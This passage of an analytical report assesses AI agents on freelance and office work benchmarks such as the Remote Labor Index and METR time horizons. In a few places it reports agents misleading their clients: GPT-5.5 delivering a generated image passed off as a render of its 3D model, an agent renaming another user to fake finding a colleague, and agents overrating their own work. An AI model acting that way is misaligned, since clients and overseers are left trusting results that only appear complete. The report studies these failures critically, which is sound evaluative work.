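The judge's error rate explains how both can be true. Suppose the judge accepts every deliverable that human evaluators accept. To reach 17.9% for GPT-5.5, it must also accept 12% of the deliverables they reject. That figure is 11% for Opus 4.8 and at most about 3% for the earlier models, since the judge accepted only about 3% of their work in total. The earlier models' failures were often obvious, such as empty files. Newer models fail in ways that are harder to spot. For example, GPT-5.5's bathroom picture looks fine, but opening the 3D model reveals the problems. The Center thinks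 an AI judge misses such failures because, like the agents it judges, it is bad at operating professional software.

A forecaster who relied on this judge would see scores jump from 3% to 18% when they had really risen to between 6% and 8%. Resetting the threshold for each new generation would solve the problem, but that requires the human evaluators the judge was meant to replace.

### 74% on one test and 4% on another

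In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had a win-or-tie rate of 74% on GDPval. But the standard version of GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, and the best score any model had reached on that test by June was 4.17%.

Most of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of work each test includes. Mazeika and colleagues had a language model classify the projects in both tests as software, research and writing, or other. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, while the index has far more projects in the "other" group, such as animation and 3D modeling. A model that writes excellent reports may be unable to tell whether an animation is in time with its voiceover.

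The researchers also left out content writing because agents could already do many of those projects, so including them would have added little information. This is sensible for a test meant to track progress, but it lowers the score. To illustrate with invented figures, if writing made up a fifth of a broader index and agents completed 80% of it, Fable 5's score would rise from 15.8% to about 29%.

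The projects on the index also take professionals longer, averaging 28.9 hours compared with about seven for GDPval tasks. But within the index, agents do no worse on longer projects, so length alone can't explain the gap.

The two standards differ too, because evaluators on the index also have to decide whether a client would accept the work. Strict grading could explain part of the gap between 74% and 4%, but hardly all of it.

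The share of remote work that agents can do therefore depends on the mix of projects. Agents scored 74% on office documents and 4% on design and media, so a client who ordered equal numbers of both would get acceptable work 39% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues argue that their index is about as diverse as the freelance market, but their comparison counts Upwork's categories rather than its jobs. They acknowledge that the jobs lean more towards software.

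### Freelance work outside the index

The researchers' rules exclude several large kinds of freelance work:

- work that requires contact with the client, such as tutoring, coaching and customer service
- work in teams or with no fixed end, such as project management
- work on a client's live systems, such as testing a website
- work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking
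- most legal work, because of personal data
- physical work, such as local photography
- mobile and desktop apps, and most kinds of professional writing

Some of these exclusions make the index harder for agents than the market is, and others make it easier. Agents are probably better at business writing than at 3D animation, but worse at projects that need weeks of messages with a client. Nobody has measured how much these effects offset each other. Mazeika and colleagues note that even an agent that scored 100% might do worse than people on the work they left out, and Hinchcliffe warns against reading 41.3% as a share of jobs.

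Tests on a company's own work suggest that this warning is justified. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real work tasks at Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2, which can complete two-fifths of the projects on the index.

### Agents paired with experts

In a November 2025 study, Upwork tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on more than 300 jobs that had already been completed on its marketplace. Experienced freelancers wrote a list of requirements for each job, checked the agent's work against it and explained what was wrong. The agent then tried again.

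The feedback helped a lot in some fields. On data science jobs, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 64% to 93%. On sales and marketing jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 17% to 31%. A round of feedback took an expert about 20 minutes.

Agents working without help completed a far higher share of Upwork's jobs than any agent had on the Remote Labor Index at the time, mainly because Upwork chose simple jobs. Each job had a fixed price below $500 and a clear description, and the researchers thought agents had a reasonable chance of completing it. The results therefore don't contradict the index's low scores, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents would complete typical freelance projects.

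Upwork also has a commercial interest in finding that agents need human experts, because it earns fees when clients hire freelancers. The finding is plausible, but a fair test would compare agents' results after expert feedback with their results after a second attempt without feedback, or after comments from another AI. The Center for AI Safety's critic agent, like Upwork's freelancers, finds faults and sends the work back. If such critics keep improving, software could provide some of the gain that Upwork credits to people, and jobs that now need an expert's corrections would start to count towards the automation rate.

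## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI

Longer tasks are harder for AI in some tests but not in others. Many forecasts assume that difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, so that agents will master hour-long jobs first, then day-long ones, then projects that last weeks. One reason to expect this is that a longer job has more steps that can go wrong. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, based the best-known chart of AI progress on this assumption, which holds for METR's software tasks. But when researchers at MIT tested AI on tasks from O*NET, success fell only slightly with length, and on the Remote Labor Index it didn't fall at all.

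### Reading off a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is correct. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Agents then attempt the same task, usually six times.

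METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve treats the log-odds of success as a straight line:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₁₀ T

Here T is the task's length in minutes. The number a reflects the agent's general ability on these tasks, and b is the success-duration slope, the change in log-odds when tasks take people ten times as long. The chance of success is

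P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b log₁₀ T))

This is 50% when the log-odds are zero, so the 50% time horizon H is

H = 10^(−a/b)

If a is 4, b is −2 and the logarithm is to base 10, the agent succeeds on 88% of 10-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 12% of 1,000-minute tasks, so its horizon is 100 minutes. METR uses logarithms to base 2, which changes the size of b but not the horizon.

METR once estimated GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, but the model's chance of success varied widely among tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across runs on the rest.

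### From minutes to a working week

These horizons have grown exponentially. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and about every 131 days from 2023 on. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and GPT-5's was 214 minutes.

The same release shows how much these figures depend on the choice of tasks. METR had enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and corrected others. The changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the late-2023 GPT-4's by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. The new set still had only 31 tasks that took people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. By May 2026 the set was too easy to measure the best models well, and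 METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR replaced the chart on November 20, 2026. The update, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

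The human times in the new task set are mostly estimates, so the "week" partly depends on judgments about how long people would need. METR also added tasks that require judgment, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker on these than on coding.

### METR's own warnings

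METR cautions that an agent with an eight-hour horizon does not work for eight hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also cannot do everything a person does in a working day. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check them, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic checks.

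METR times people who don't know the project beforehand, so it suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be faster. The time horizon therefore matches freelance projects better than the work of long-serving employees.

Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original research, also cautioned in a January 2026 note for METR that the margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 4.5 then had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from under two hours to more than 20. He doubts that a firm can delegate everything shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. When METR applied its method to other fields, horizons for math were similar to those for software, but horizons for computer work that depends on seeing the screen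 were 40 to 100 times shorter.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a website of math puzzles that people solve by programming. It also fits a quite different curve and gets horizons of similar size. It describes these horizons as summaries specific to one benchmark, not as measurements of how AI solves problems. The method can therefore rank models well on one kind of work without showing how they would do on another.

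### Office tasks graded by workers

The main challenge to METR's picture is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study of office work by the research group MIT FutureTech. It contrasts two ways in which AI could take over tasks. In a crashing wave, AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, so AI goes from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on tasks of a certain length, then moves on to longer ones. In a rising tide, the success rate changes little with task length, so AI gets better at short and long tasks together.

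The researchers had GPT-4 select the O*NET task statements for which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time the task takes. They wrote two concrete assignments for each statement and kept only those that people with experience of the job considered realistic. They tested more than 40 language models, with five attempting each assignment. Evaluators who had also done the job reported how long the assignment would take a person and rated each response from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A response counts as a success if it scores at least 7, meaning it is "minimally sufficient" without edits.

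The July 2026 revision of the study covers more than 6,000 tasks and 60,000 evaluations. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. According to MIT Sloan, the success rate was only six to seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long.

In the April version, which had about 17,000 evaluations, Mertens and colleagues estimated the log-odds of success as 1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀ T, where T is the task length in minutes. The table compares that curve with the steep one from the earlier example.

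| Human time | Steep curve (b = −2) | MIT curve, April version (b = −0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 88% | 69% |
| 100 minutes | 50% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (17 hours) | 12% | 54% |
| 10,000 minutes (167 hours) | 2% | 46% |

The agent with the steep curve is much better at 10-minute tasks, but its horizon is 100 minutes, while the agent with the flat curve has a horizon of 55 hours. A longer horizon doesn't necessarily make an agent more useful, because usefulness depends on which tasks a client has.

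In the April version, slopes also differ between groups of occupations. In about a quarter of the groups, success clearly declined with task length, with slopes from −0.25 to −0.93. At a starting success rate of 60%, a slope of −0.93 means a drop of about 23 points for a tenfold increase in length. In the remaining groups, the slopes were statistically indistinguishable from zero, though some may be real but too small to detect with only part of the data in each group. Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the test covered only the text-based tasks.

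Newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length. For the leading models, the slope was −0.31 before 2025 and −0.32 afterwards, so almost all the progress was an increase in a. Larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks, and had a steeper slope (−0.36, compared with −0.26). These results give no evidence that the slope for text work was moving towards the steep curves typical of software tasks.

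### What a flat slope does to a horizon

When the slope is flat, a tiny improvement in success produces a huge increase in the horizon. The formula for H shows why. If a rises by 0.1 and b stays the same, the horizon grows by a factor of

10^(0.1/|b|)

A rise of 0.1 in log-odds lifts the success rate on tasks at the old horizon from 50% to 52.5%. If the slope b is −2, this improvement multiplies the horizon by 1.12, for example from 100 minutes to 112. If b is −0.31, it multiplies the horizon by 2.1. If b is zero, the success rate is the same at every length, so the curve never crosses 50% and the agent has no horizon.

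In a larger example from the July figures, going from 60% to 70% success on tasks of an hour and a half adds 0.44 to the log-odds. This would make the horizon 27 times longer with the April slope of −0.31, but only 1.7 times longer with a slope of −2.

The choice of quality standard has an even stronger effect. The April version reports separate curves for responses of minimally sufficient, average and superior quality. The success rates and horizons below come from those curves.

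| Standard | Log-odds of success | Success on 100-minute tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 1.09 − 0.31 log₁₀ T | 62% | 55 hours |
| Average quality | 0.62 − 0.30 log₁₀ T | 51% | 2 hours |
| Superior quality | −0.56 − 0.23 log₁₀ T | 27% | 0.2 seconds |

Raising the required quality from "minimally sufficient" to "average quality" lowers the success rate on a 100-minute task by 11 percentage points, a meaningful but unsurprising difference. It also cuts the horizon from more than a working week to two hours. For superior quality, the formula gives a horizon of a fifth of a second, which is absurd given that the shortest tasks in the study take about 10 minutes.

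Two studies can therefore report the same doubling time even when progress is very different. In April, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the horizon for office tasks doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's 3.6 months for its new task set. If the slope of success against task length is −0.31, one doubling raises success at the old horizon by only about two percentage points, from 50% to 52%. If the slope is −2, it raises success by 15 points, to 65%. A freelance client would notice the larger improvement but hardly notice the smaller one. When the slope is flat, forecasters should extrapolate the success rate instead of the horizon.

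### No decline on freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index records how long a professional took to complete each project. To check whether agents did worse on longer projects, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by this time and calculated each model's pass rate in every group. Pass rates were flat or rose slightly with length, and the Center decided not to report time horizons for the index.

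The Center's explanation is that, in such varied work, the time a task takes a person doesn't reliably indicate how difficult it is for AI. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a skilled person but beyond current models. Some digital art and coding takes a person hours, but models finish it in minutes.

Few projects succeeded, so the evidence is stronger against a steep slope than against a gentle one. Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% of the projects, and the median project took 11.5 hours. If 15.8% is also its pass rate at the median, then with a slope of −2 it would pass 58% of projects that take just over an hour and 2.5% of those that take 115 hours, which would be an obvious difference. With MIT's slope of −0.31, the two rates would be 20% and 12%, and with only 38 successes, chance could easily hide such a small decline. The index's finding of no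 decline may therefore be consistent with the gentle decline in the MIT study.

### A bend in METR's own curve

Even among METR's software tasks, difficulty doesn't always rise steadily with length. In METR's formula, difficulty rises by the same amount every time a task's length doubles. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a single curve for all the AI systems, which can be steep in some places and flat in others.

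In the fuller version of Nguyen and Fithian's model, each task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, its family of similar tasks, and chance. This approach comes from item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions together. Nguyen and Fithian tested it by dividing the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Their models were more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. The gains were mostly too small to confirm for any single AI system, and came largely from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

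A reanalysis of METR's data found that difficulty barely changes for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost in a straight line elsewhere. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. A flat slope in the MIT data has the same effect, but in METR's data the effect is limited to this one range of task lengths. The GPT-4 generation is affected most, and some of those models' new estimates fall outside METR's 95% ranges.

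In their re-analysis, Nguyen and Fithian accept METR's main trend of exponential growth. When they converted their estimates of each system's general ability to METR's scale, the results matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on software tasks, even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

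*BRIDGE* (2026) also finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty for this kind of work, accounting for 81% of the variation in how hard METR's tasks are for AI. It uses that relationship to estimate human times for tasks in other tests, including GDPval, but checks the estimates only on programming and cybersecurity tasks. The MIT results make its estimates for GDPval's office documents look doubtful.

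Nguyen and Fithian have data on tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line, since difficulty could level off again or rise sharply. METR's new task set includes longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates, so a bend in the curve would be hard to tell from errors in those estimates.

### Why the tests disagree

Mixing different kinds of work can flatten the curve even if length strongly affects success within each kind. Suppose an agent has a slope of −2 on two kinds of project, with a horizon of 6 minutes for one and 100 hours for the other. On one-hour projects, it passes 12% of the harder kind and 98% of the easier kind, for an average of 55%. On ten-hour projects, the rates are 2% and 88%, for an average of 45%. Pooling the two kinds gives a slope of about −0.4.

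This mixing fits the Remote Labor Index, which covers 23 fields, and METR's finding that horizons differ between fields by up to a factor of 100. It also fits the results of repeated attempts at the same task. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard, METR's straight-line model would predict that an agent's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happens in 83% of cases, so whether an agent can complete a task depends largely on something other than the task's length.

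Mixing different kinds of work is not the whole explanation. When Mertens and colleagues adjusted for differences between occupations and models, the slope stayed between −0.22 and −0.32. One occupation can still include very different kinds of work, but its tasks should have more in common than those in the full sample. Mixing is also a hard way to explain the SWE-Lancer results, because all the jobs come from one company's app. Kwa notes that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours of work, didn't correlate with whether models completed it, and says the reason is still a mystery.

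Tasks can also be long for different reasons. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the slope may reflect how many steps in a task depend on each other. Suppose these steps are equally difficult and each succeeds or fails independently. If their number grew in proportion to human time, an agent that passed 62% of 100-minute tasks would pass fewer than 1% of tasks ten times as long. The April curve gives 54%, which would correspond to only 27% more steps. A person may need ten times as long because there is ten times as much to read and type, which adds little difficulty for a language model.

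METR deliberately excludes tasks that are long only because they repeat independent work. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people could divide the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. METR therefore chooses tasks that are long because their steps depend on each other, while the MIT sample and the Remote Labor Index don't select for this. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement, and it means both results can be right. A forecaster can apply a METR-style slope to a project that is one long chain of dependent steps, but not to a catalog of 500 product descriptions.

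The MIT curve could also be too flat because evaluators estimated how long each task would take, and random errors in those estimates weaken the measured link between length and success. But even if such errors caused half the variation in reported lengths (on the log scale), the true slope would only be about twice as steep, or −0.6. Such errors are also a poor explanation for the flat pass rates on the Remote Labor Index, where the times come from the professionals who did the projects.

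How researchers select tasks may matter more. Mertens and colleagues dropped tasks that GPT-4 classified as impossible for a language model to speed up, which removed much of the work that AI would have failed at. That raises the average success rate, and it also flattens the curve if GPT-4 rejected a larger share of the hard long tasks than of the hard short ones. Testing a sample of the rejected tasks would show how large the effect is. Kwa says that METR mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could also bias its results, even though METR tries to be equally fair to people and models.

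Lenient grading is another possible explanation. The MIT evaluators judged a written response by imagining a manager's reaction, whereas evaluators on the Remote Labor Index compare the agent's files with a professional's. A mistake in a week's analysis is easier to miss than one in a short email, so long tasks may have received more generous ratings. Leniency probably helps explain the high MIT success rates, but it explains the slope less well, because the Remote Labor Index has strict graders and shows no decline with length. The MIT slope also didn't get steeper under the stricter quality standards, although evaluators who overlook a mistake will overlook it under any standard.

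### Horizons inside AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had given them than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the size of this gap. According to Faisal's summary, the models' horizon at 80% success was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam also extrapolated horizons from METR's chart, using an index that combines many benchmarks, and these were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

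These ratios are evidence that benchmark horizons don't carry over directly to work inside a company, but they don't show how much worse the models did there. For OpenAI, the extrapolated horizon is 33 × 16 minutes, or nearly nine hours, so the benchmarks imply 80% success on tasks of that length. If the slope for OpenAI's internal work is −2, the actual success rate on those tasks would be 16%, which is 64 percentage points lower. If the slope is −0.31, as in the MIT study, the rate would be 71%, and a gap of only nine percentage points would have been enough to make the horizon 33 times too long.

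## Where agents fail on long work

A freelance project's length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will complete it, so forecasters need to know why agents fail. The most detailed counts of these failures come from the first results of the Remote Labor Index, in October 2025. Mazeika and colleagues sorted evaluators' written explanations of their verdicts, from roughly 400 evaluations, into four kinds of fault.

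| Fault | Share of deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes, robotic voice-overs |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video for a client who wanted eight minutes, missing source files |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% | Empty files, unusable formats |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each 3D view |

The shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable can have several faults. Scale AI gives the same figures and says failed projects often had several of these faults at once. If every deliverable had at least one fault, at most 13.7% had more than one, which doesn't fit that claim well. But evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw, so they probably left other faults unrecorded.

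For 54.4% of the deliverables, evaluators recorded no complaint about quality and rejected the work because files were corrupt, parts were missing or the pieces didn't match. Later results suggest that agents were not close to completing these projects, even though an empty file is easier to fix than a bad design. By July 2026, a critic agent was opening each deliverable and comparing it with the brief, which should catch most empty files and eight-second videos. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still completed only 6.3% and 8.3% of projects. If the critic did catch most of the obvious faults, those faults had previously kept evaluators from noticing poor quality.

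One jewelry project shows how the faults have changed. In 2025, an agent had to change the cut of the diamond in a picture of a ring. It ignored the picture and submitted two newly generated images, which looked amateurish and showed two different rings. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published newer models' attempts at what seems to be the same project. The client wants an emerald-cut stone replaced with a marquise cut, which is long and pointed at both ends, in an updated 3D model and in realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Claude Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier agents' work. The Center's remaining complaint was that the prongs, the small claws that hold the stone, were crude, which a jeweler would notice at once but many other people would not.

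### Which projects succeeded in 2025

The six agents in the main 2025 results produced 25 acceptable deliverables between them, and some of these may be for the same project. They were mostly creative work with sound and images:

- sound effects for a retro video game
- separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment
- joining voice-overs to opening and closing music
- advertisements and logos

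Agents also succeeded at writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts.

Scale AI concluded that agents are good at creating things from scratch and bad at complex editing or following precise, multi-step briefs. The ring fits that conclusion, but separating a voice from its accompaniment and joining voice-overs to music fit it less well, because both involve editing existing recordings.

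Mazeika and colleagues more convincingly attribute many failures to agents being unable to check their work and fix mistakes, especially in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out. Agents succeeded where the main difficulty was processing text or creating an image. This explanation can also fit the audio jobs, because existing software can split or join recordings with little for the agent to inspect.

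Forecasters could not tell from either explanation how fast the failure rate would fall. Scale AI took the 97.5% failure rate as evidence against imminent, widespread automation. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2's failure rate was 58.7%. A list of what agents can't do helps forecasters choose what to track, but it doesn't help them estimate when agents will be able to do those things.

### Agents that approve their own work

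An agent decides when a project is finished, so one that overrates its work stops too early. The Center for AI Safety found that working agents tend to be too optimistic about their output and rarely examine it critically. Spending in 2025 fits this finding. The average deliverable cost $2.34 under a limit of $30, which left more than 90% of the money unspent. Agents that handed in work such as an eight-second video had not run out of resources. According to the Center, adding a critic gives the working agent a reason to continue, so extra spending produces better deliverables.

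An AI critic can miss the same faults as the agent it reviews. The Center's automated judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 deliverables, while human evaluators accepted only 15, so at least 28 of the judge's 43 approvals (65%) were wrong. The judge also had the professional's version for comparison, which a critic working on a new project would not have. A critic can still improve the work by finding some of the faults, but its approval is weak evidence that a client would be satisfied.

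GPT-5.5's bathroom design is the clearest example of a fault that such a reviewer can miss. A render is a picture that software calculates from a 3D model, so it shows what the model contains. GPT-5.5 made its picture with an image generator instead, so the Center calls it faked. A client who looked only at the picture might approve a design that isn't in the 3D model, and discover the problem when a builder needed the measurements.

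The Center doesn't establish why GPT-5.5 did this. It may have failed to get a good render and fallen back on the image generator, or it may not have treated matching the picture to the model as a requirement. The effect on the client is the same either way. The failure also resembles the 2025 ring case, where an agent used generated pictures in place of the edit the client had ordered, though those pictures looked amateurish and the bathroom picture looks professional.

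Faults like this make grading harder as agents improve. In 2025, evaluators had up to 20 minutes to judge whether a project was acceptable, and took 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluators to agree less often as deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and allowing more time. Clients can also reject an empty folder in seconds, but if a bad 3D model comes with a good picture, they need someone who can open the model and understand it to find the fault.

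### Seeing the screen and using the software

Many professional programs have menus, toolbars and a canvas, and an agent has to operate them through images of the screen. In the Center's 2026 setup, the agent takes a screenshot, clicks or types something, then takes another screenshot. This works for a spreadsheet, which stays still between screenshots, but works badly for a real-time game, where much of the action happens between them. That is probably one reason the models still couldn't playtest such a game in July 2026.

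In 2025, GPT-5 did no better with a desktop than with typed commands. Evaluators compared pairs of agents' deliverables, including failed ones, and Mazeika and colleagues converted these comparisons into Elo ratings. GPT-5 scored 436.7 with typed commands and 431.6 with the desktop. A five-point difference means that evaluators would prefer the typed-command version about 51% of the time. GPT-5 couldn't take advantage of graphical programs, which should have helped on design projects.

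Agents can often avoid the graphical interface. Blender, a 3D modeling program on the Center's list of over 30 applications, accepts instructions written in Python, and OpenSCAD, another 3D program, builds models entirely from code. An agent that programs well can therefore make a 3D model without using the menus, but it still has to look at the result to catch errors such as a chair that goes through a wall. For this kind of work, poor vision is probably a bigger obstacle than clumsy use of the software.

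Agents have clearly improved at some visual work. One project on the index is an animated advertisement of about 60 seconds for a tree-care company, for which the client supplies only a voice-over recording. The Center found that newer models' animation was smoother and matched the sound better. An agent can examine a video like this frame by frame, but it can't do that with a game that reacts to the player. As of July, agents still couldn't transcribe music, which requires accurate hearing.

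### Work that nobody can check quickly

A coding agent can run its code and see whether the tests pass, but there is no similar test for a research plan, whose quality may not be clear for months. The difference also affects training. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and math, where a program can check the answers. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

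In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, but it still occasionally misunderstood subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it misjudged which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

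In November, METR (2026) judged the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better at verifiable tasks than Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. Its main evidence was a strong result on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

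Kinniment and colleagues included two judgment tasks in METR's new capability report. In one, models designed tests of AI systthat METR might use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Both also report that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas it rated models a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These ratings suggest a less complete failure than the rejection of every design does, since a model can be just above METR's bar and still not produce a design that a researcher would choose to run.

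In the other task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the same material as in September, when METR (2026) included the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset among five tasks for testing Opus 5.5. The dataset comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). According to *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which used it to test other models, it contains 287 positions and 763 critiques of them, all by human writers. A person rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven points, including how central its objection is to the position and how strong it is. If the person found the critique reasonably clear, the model's error is

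error = 0.5 × |overall| + 0.2 × |centrality × strength| + 0.1 × |clarity| + 0.1 × |correctness| + 0.05 × |dead weight| + 0.05 × |single issue|

Each pair of vertical bars stands for the difference between the model's rating and the person's. Suppose the model rates a moderately strong critique as decisive. The person gives it 0.7 overall, 0.8 for centrality and 0.5 for strength, while the model gives it 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0. The overall ratings differ by 0.2, and centrality times strength differs by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If they agree on everything else, the error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18.

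This method measures judgment by treating one person's ratings as correct, but a model that disagrees with that person may still have a defensible view. Other people could disagree with the reference rater too, so comparing the model's error with theirs is more informative than the model's error alone.

### A widening gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The best supporting numbers come from Naam, who reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam also argues that benchmarks, even in computer science, favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

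The claim is plausible but hard to confirm. METR's ratings for designing evaluations rose from "clearly below" to "borderline above" the bar in a year, while time horizons on verifiable tasks grew about tenfold. These two changes have no common unit. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, and Faisal notes that METR has only a few such tasks. Also, when success rates barely change with task length, a small difference in success can produce a huge ratio between time horizons.

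Agents have improved quickly at freelance projects, even though no program can reliably decide whether a client would accept a logo, an animation or a floor plan. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months. An experienced person can usually judge such a deliverable in minutes, given the brief and a professional's version for comparison, whereas even an expert may have to wait to learn whether a new research direction is good. The time and money needed to judge the work therefore seem more useful for forecasting than whether a program can mark it. By that measure, most projects on the index are much closer to software than to choosing a research direction.

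### Missing context and colleagues

The Remote Labor Index can't show how agents deal with clients or colleagues, because the brief contains everything they need and they aren't allowed to ask questions. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software company for this purpose in *TheAgentCompany*. It has internal websites for code, files, project plans and chat, and language models play the colleagues. The researchers used O*NET to help choose the kinds of jobs, then wrote 175 tasks in areas such as software, project management, human resources and finance. Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent's score on it is

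score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't. In the first results, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of tasks and had an average score of 34.4%. Together, these figures mean that it earned about 45% of the available points, nearly twice the share of tasks that it finished.

The agents' mistakes were often social. One asked a colleague whom to introduce itself to next, but never contacted the person the colleague named. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it gave a different user that person's name. Like GPT-5.5's bathroom picture, this only appeared to solve the problem. Agents did better on software tasks than on administrative and financial tasks that most people would find easier.

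In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of missing information more directly, using sales and customer service tasks. Leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when they received a single complete request, but only about 35% when they had to get details from a simulated customer over several exchanges.

These agents are old, and newer ones are much better at finding information in files, as their APEX-Agents scores show. Evidence on how well agents work with colleagues is less current. Simulated colleagues answer immediately and have no competing priorities, so even a high score would be weak evidence of how an agent would do in a real office. None of the six models that Hong tried on Epoch AI's work met the institute's standard for employees, but the trial involved only one employer.

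Agents fail at some real work even when they have all the context they need. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used tasks from large open-source software projects, where developers hold all their discussions in public. METR reviewed every task and found that none required private knowledge. Agents still did much worse when people judged the result as a whole than when a program ran tests. A firm that gives its agents complete access to documents and messages can still expect some work that passes the automatic checks but isn't good enough to use.

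### Length, tools, senses and checking

The kinds of failure have shrunk at different rates. The table compares the earlier evidence with the latest available.

| Failure | Earlier evidence | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or missing files | 36% to 53% of deliverables in 2025 | Probably much rarer, but with no new count |
| Amateurish visual work | A large part of the 46% with poor quality in 2025 | Much improved, but still a reason for rejection in July 2026 |
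| Using graphical software | GPT-5 did no better with a desktop in 2025 | Still among agents' weakest skills in July 2026 |
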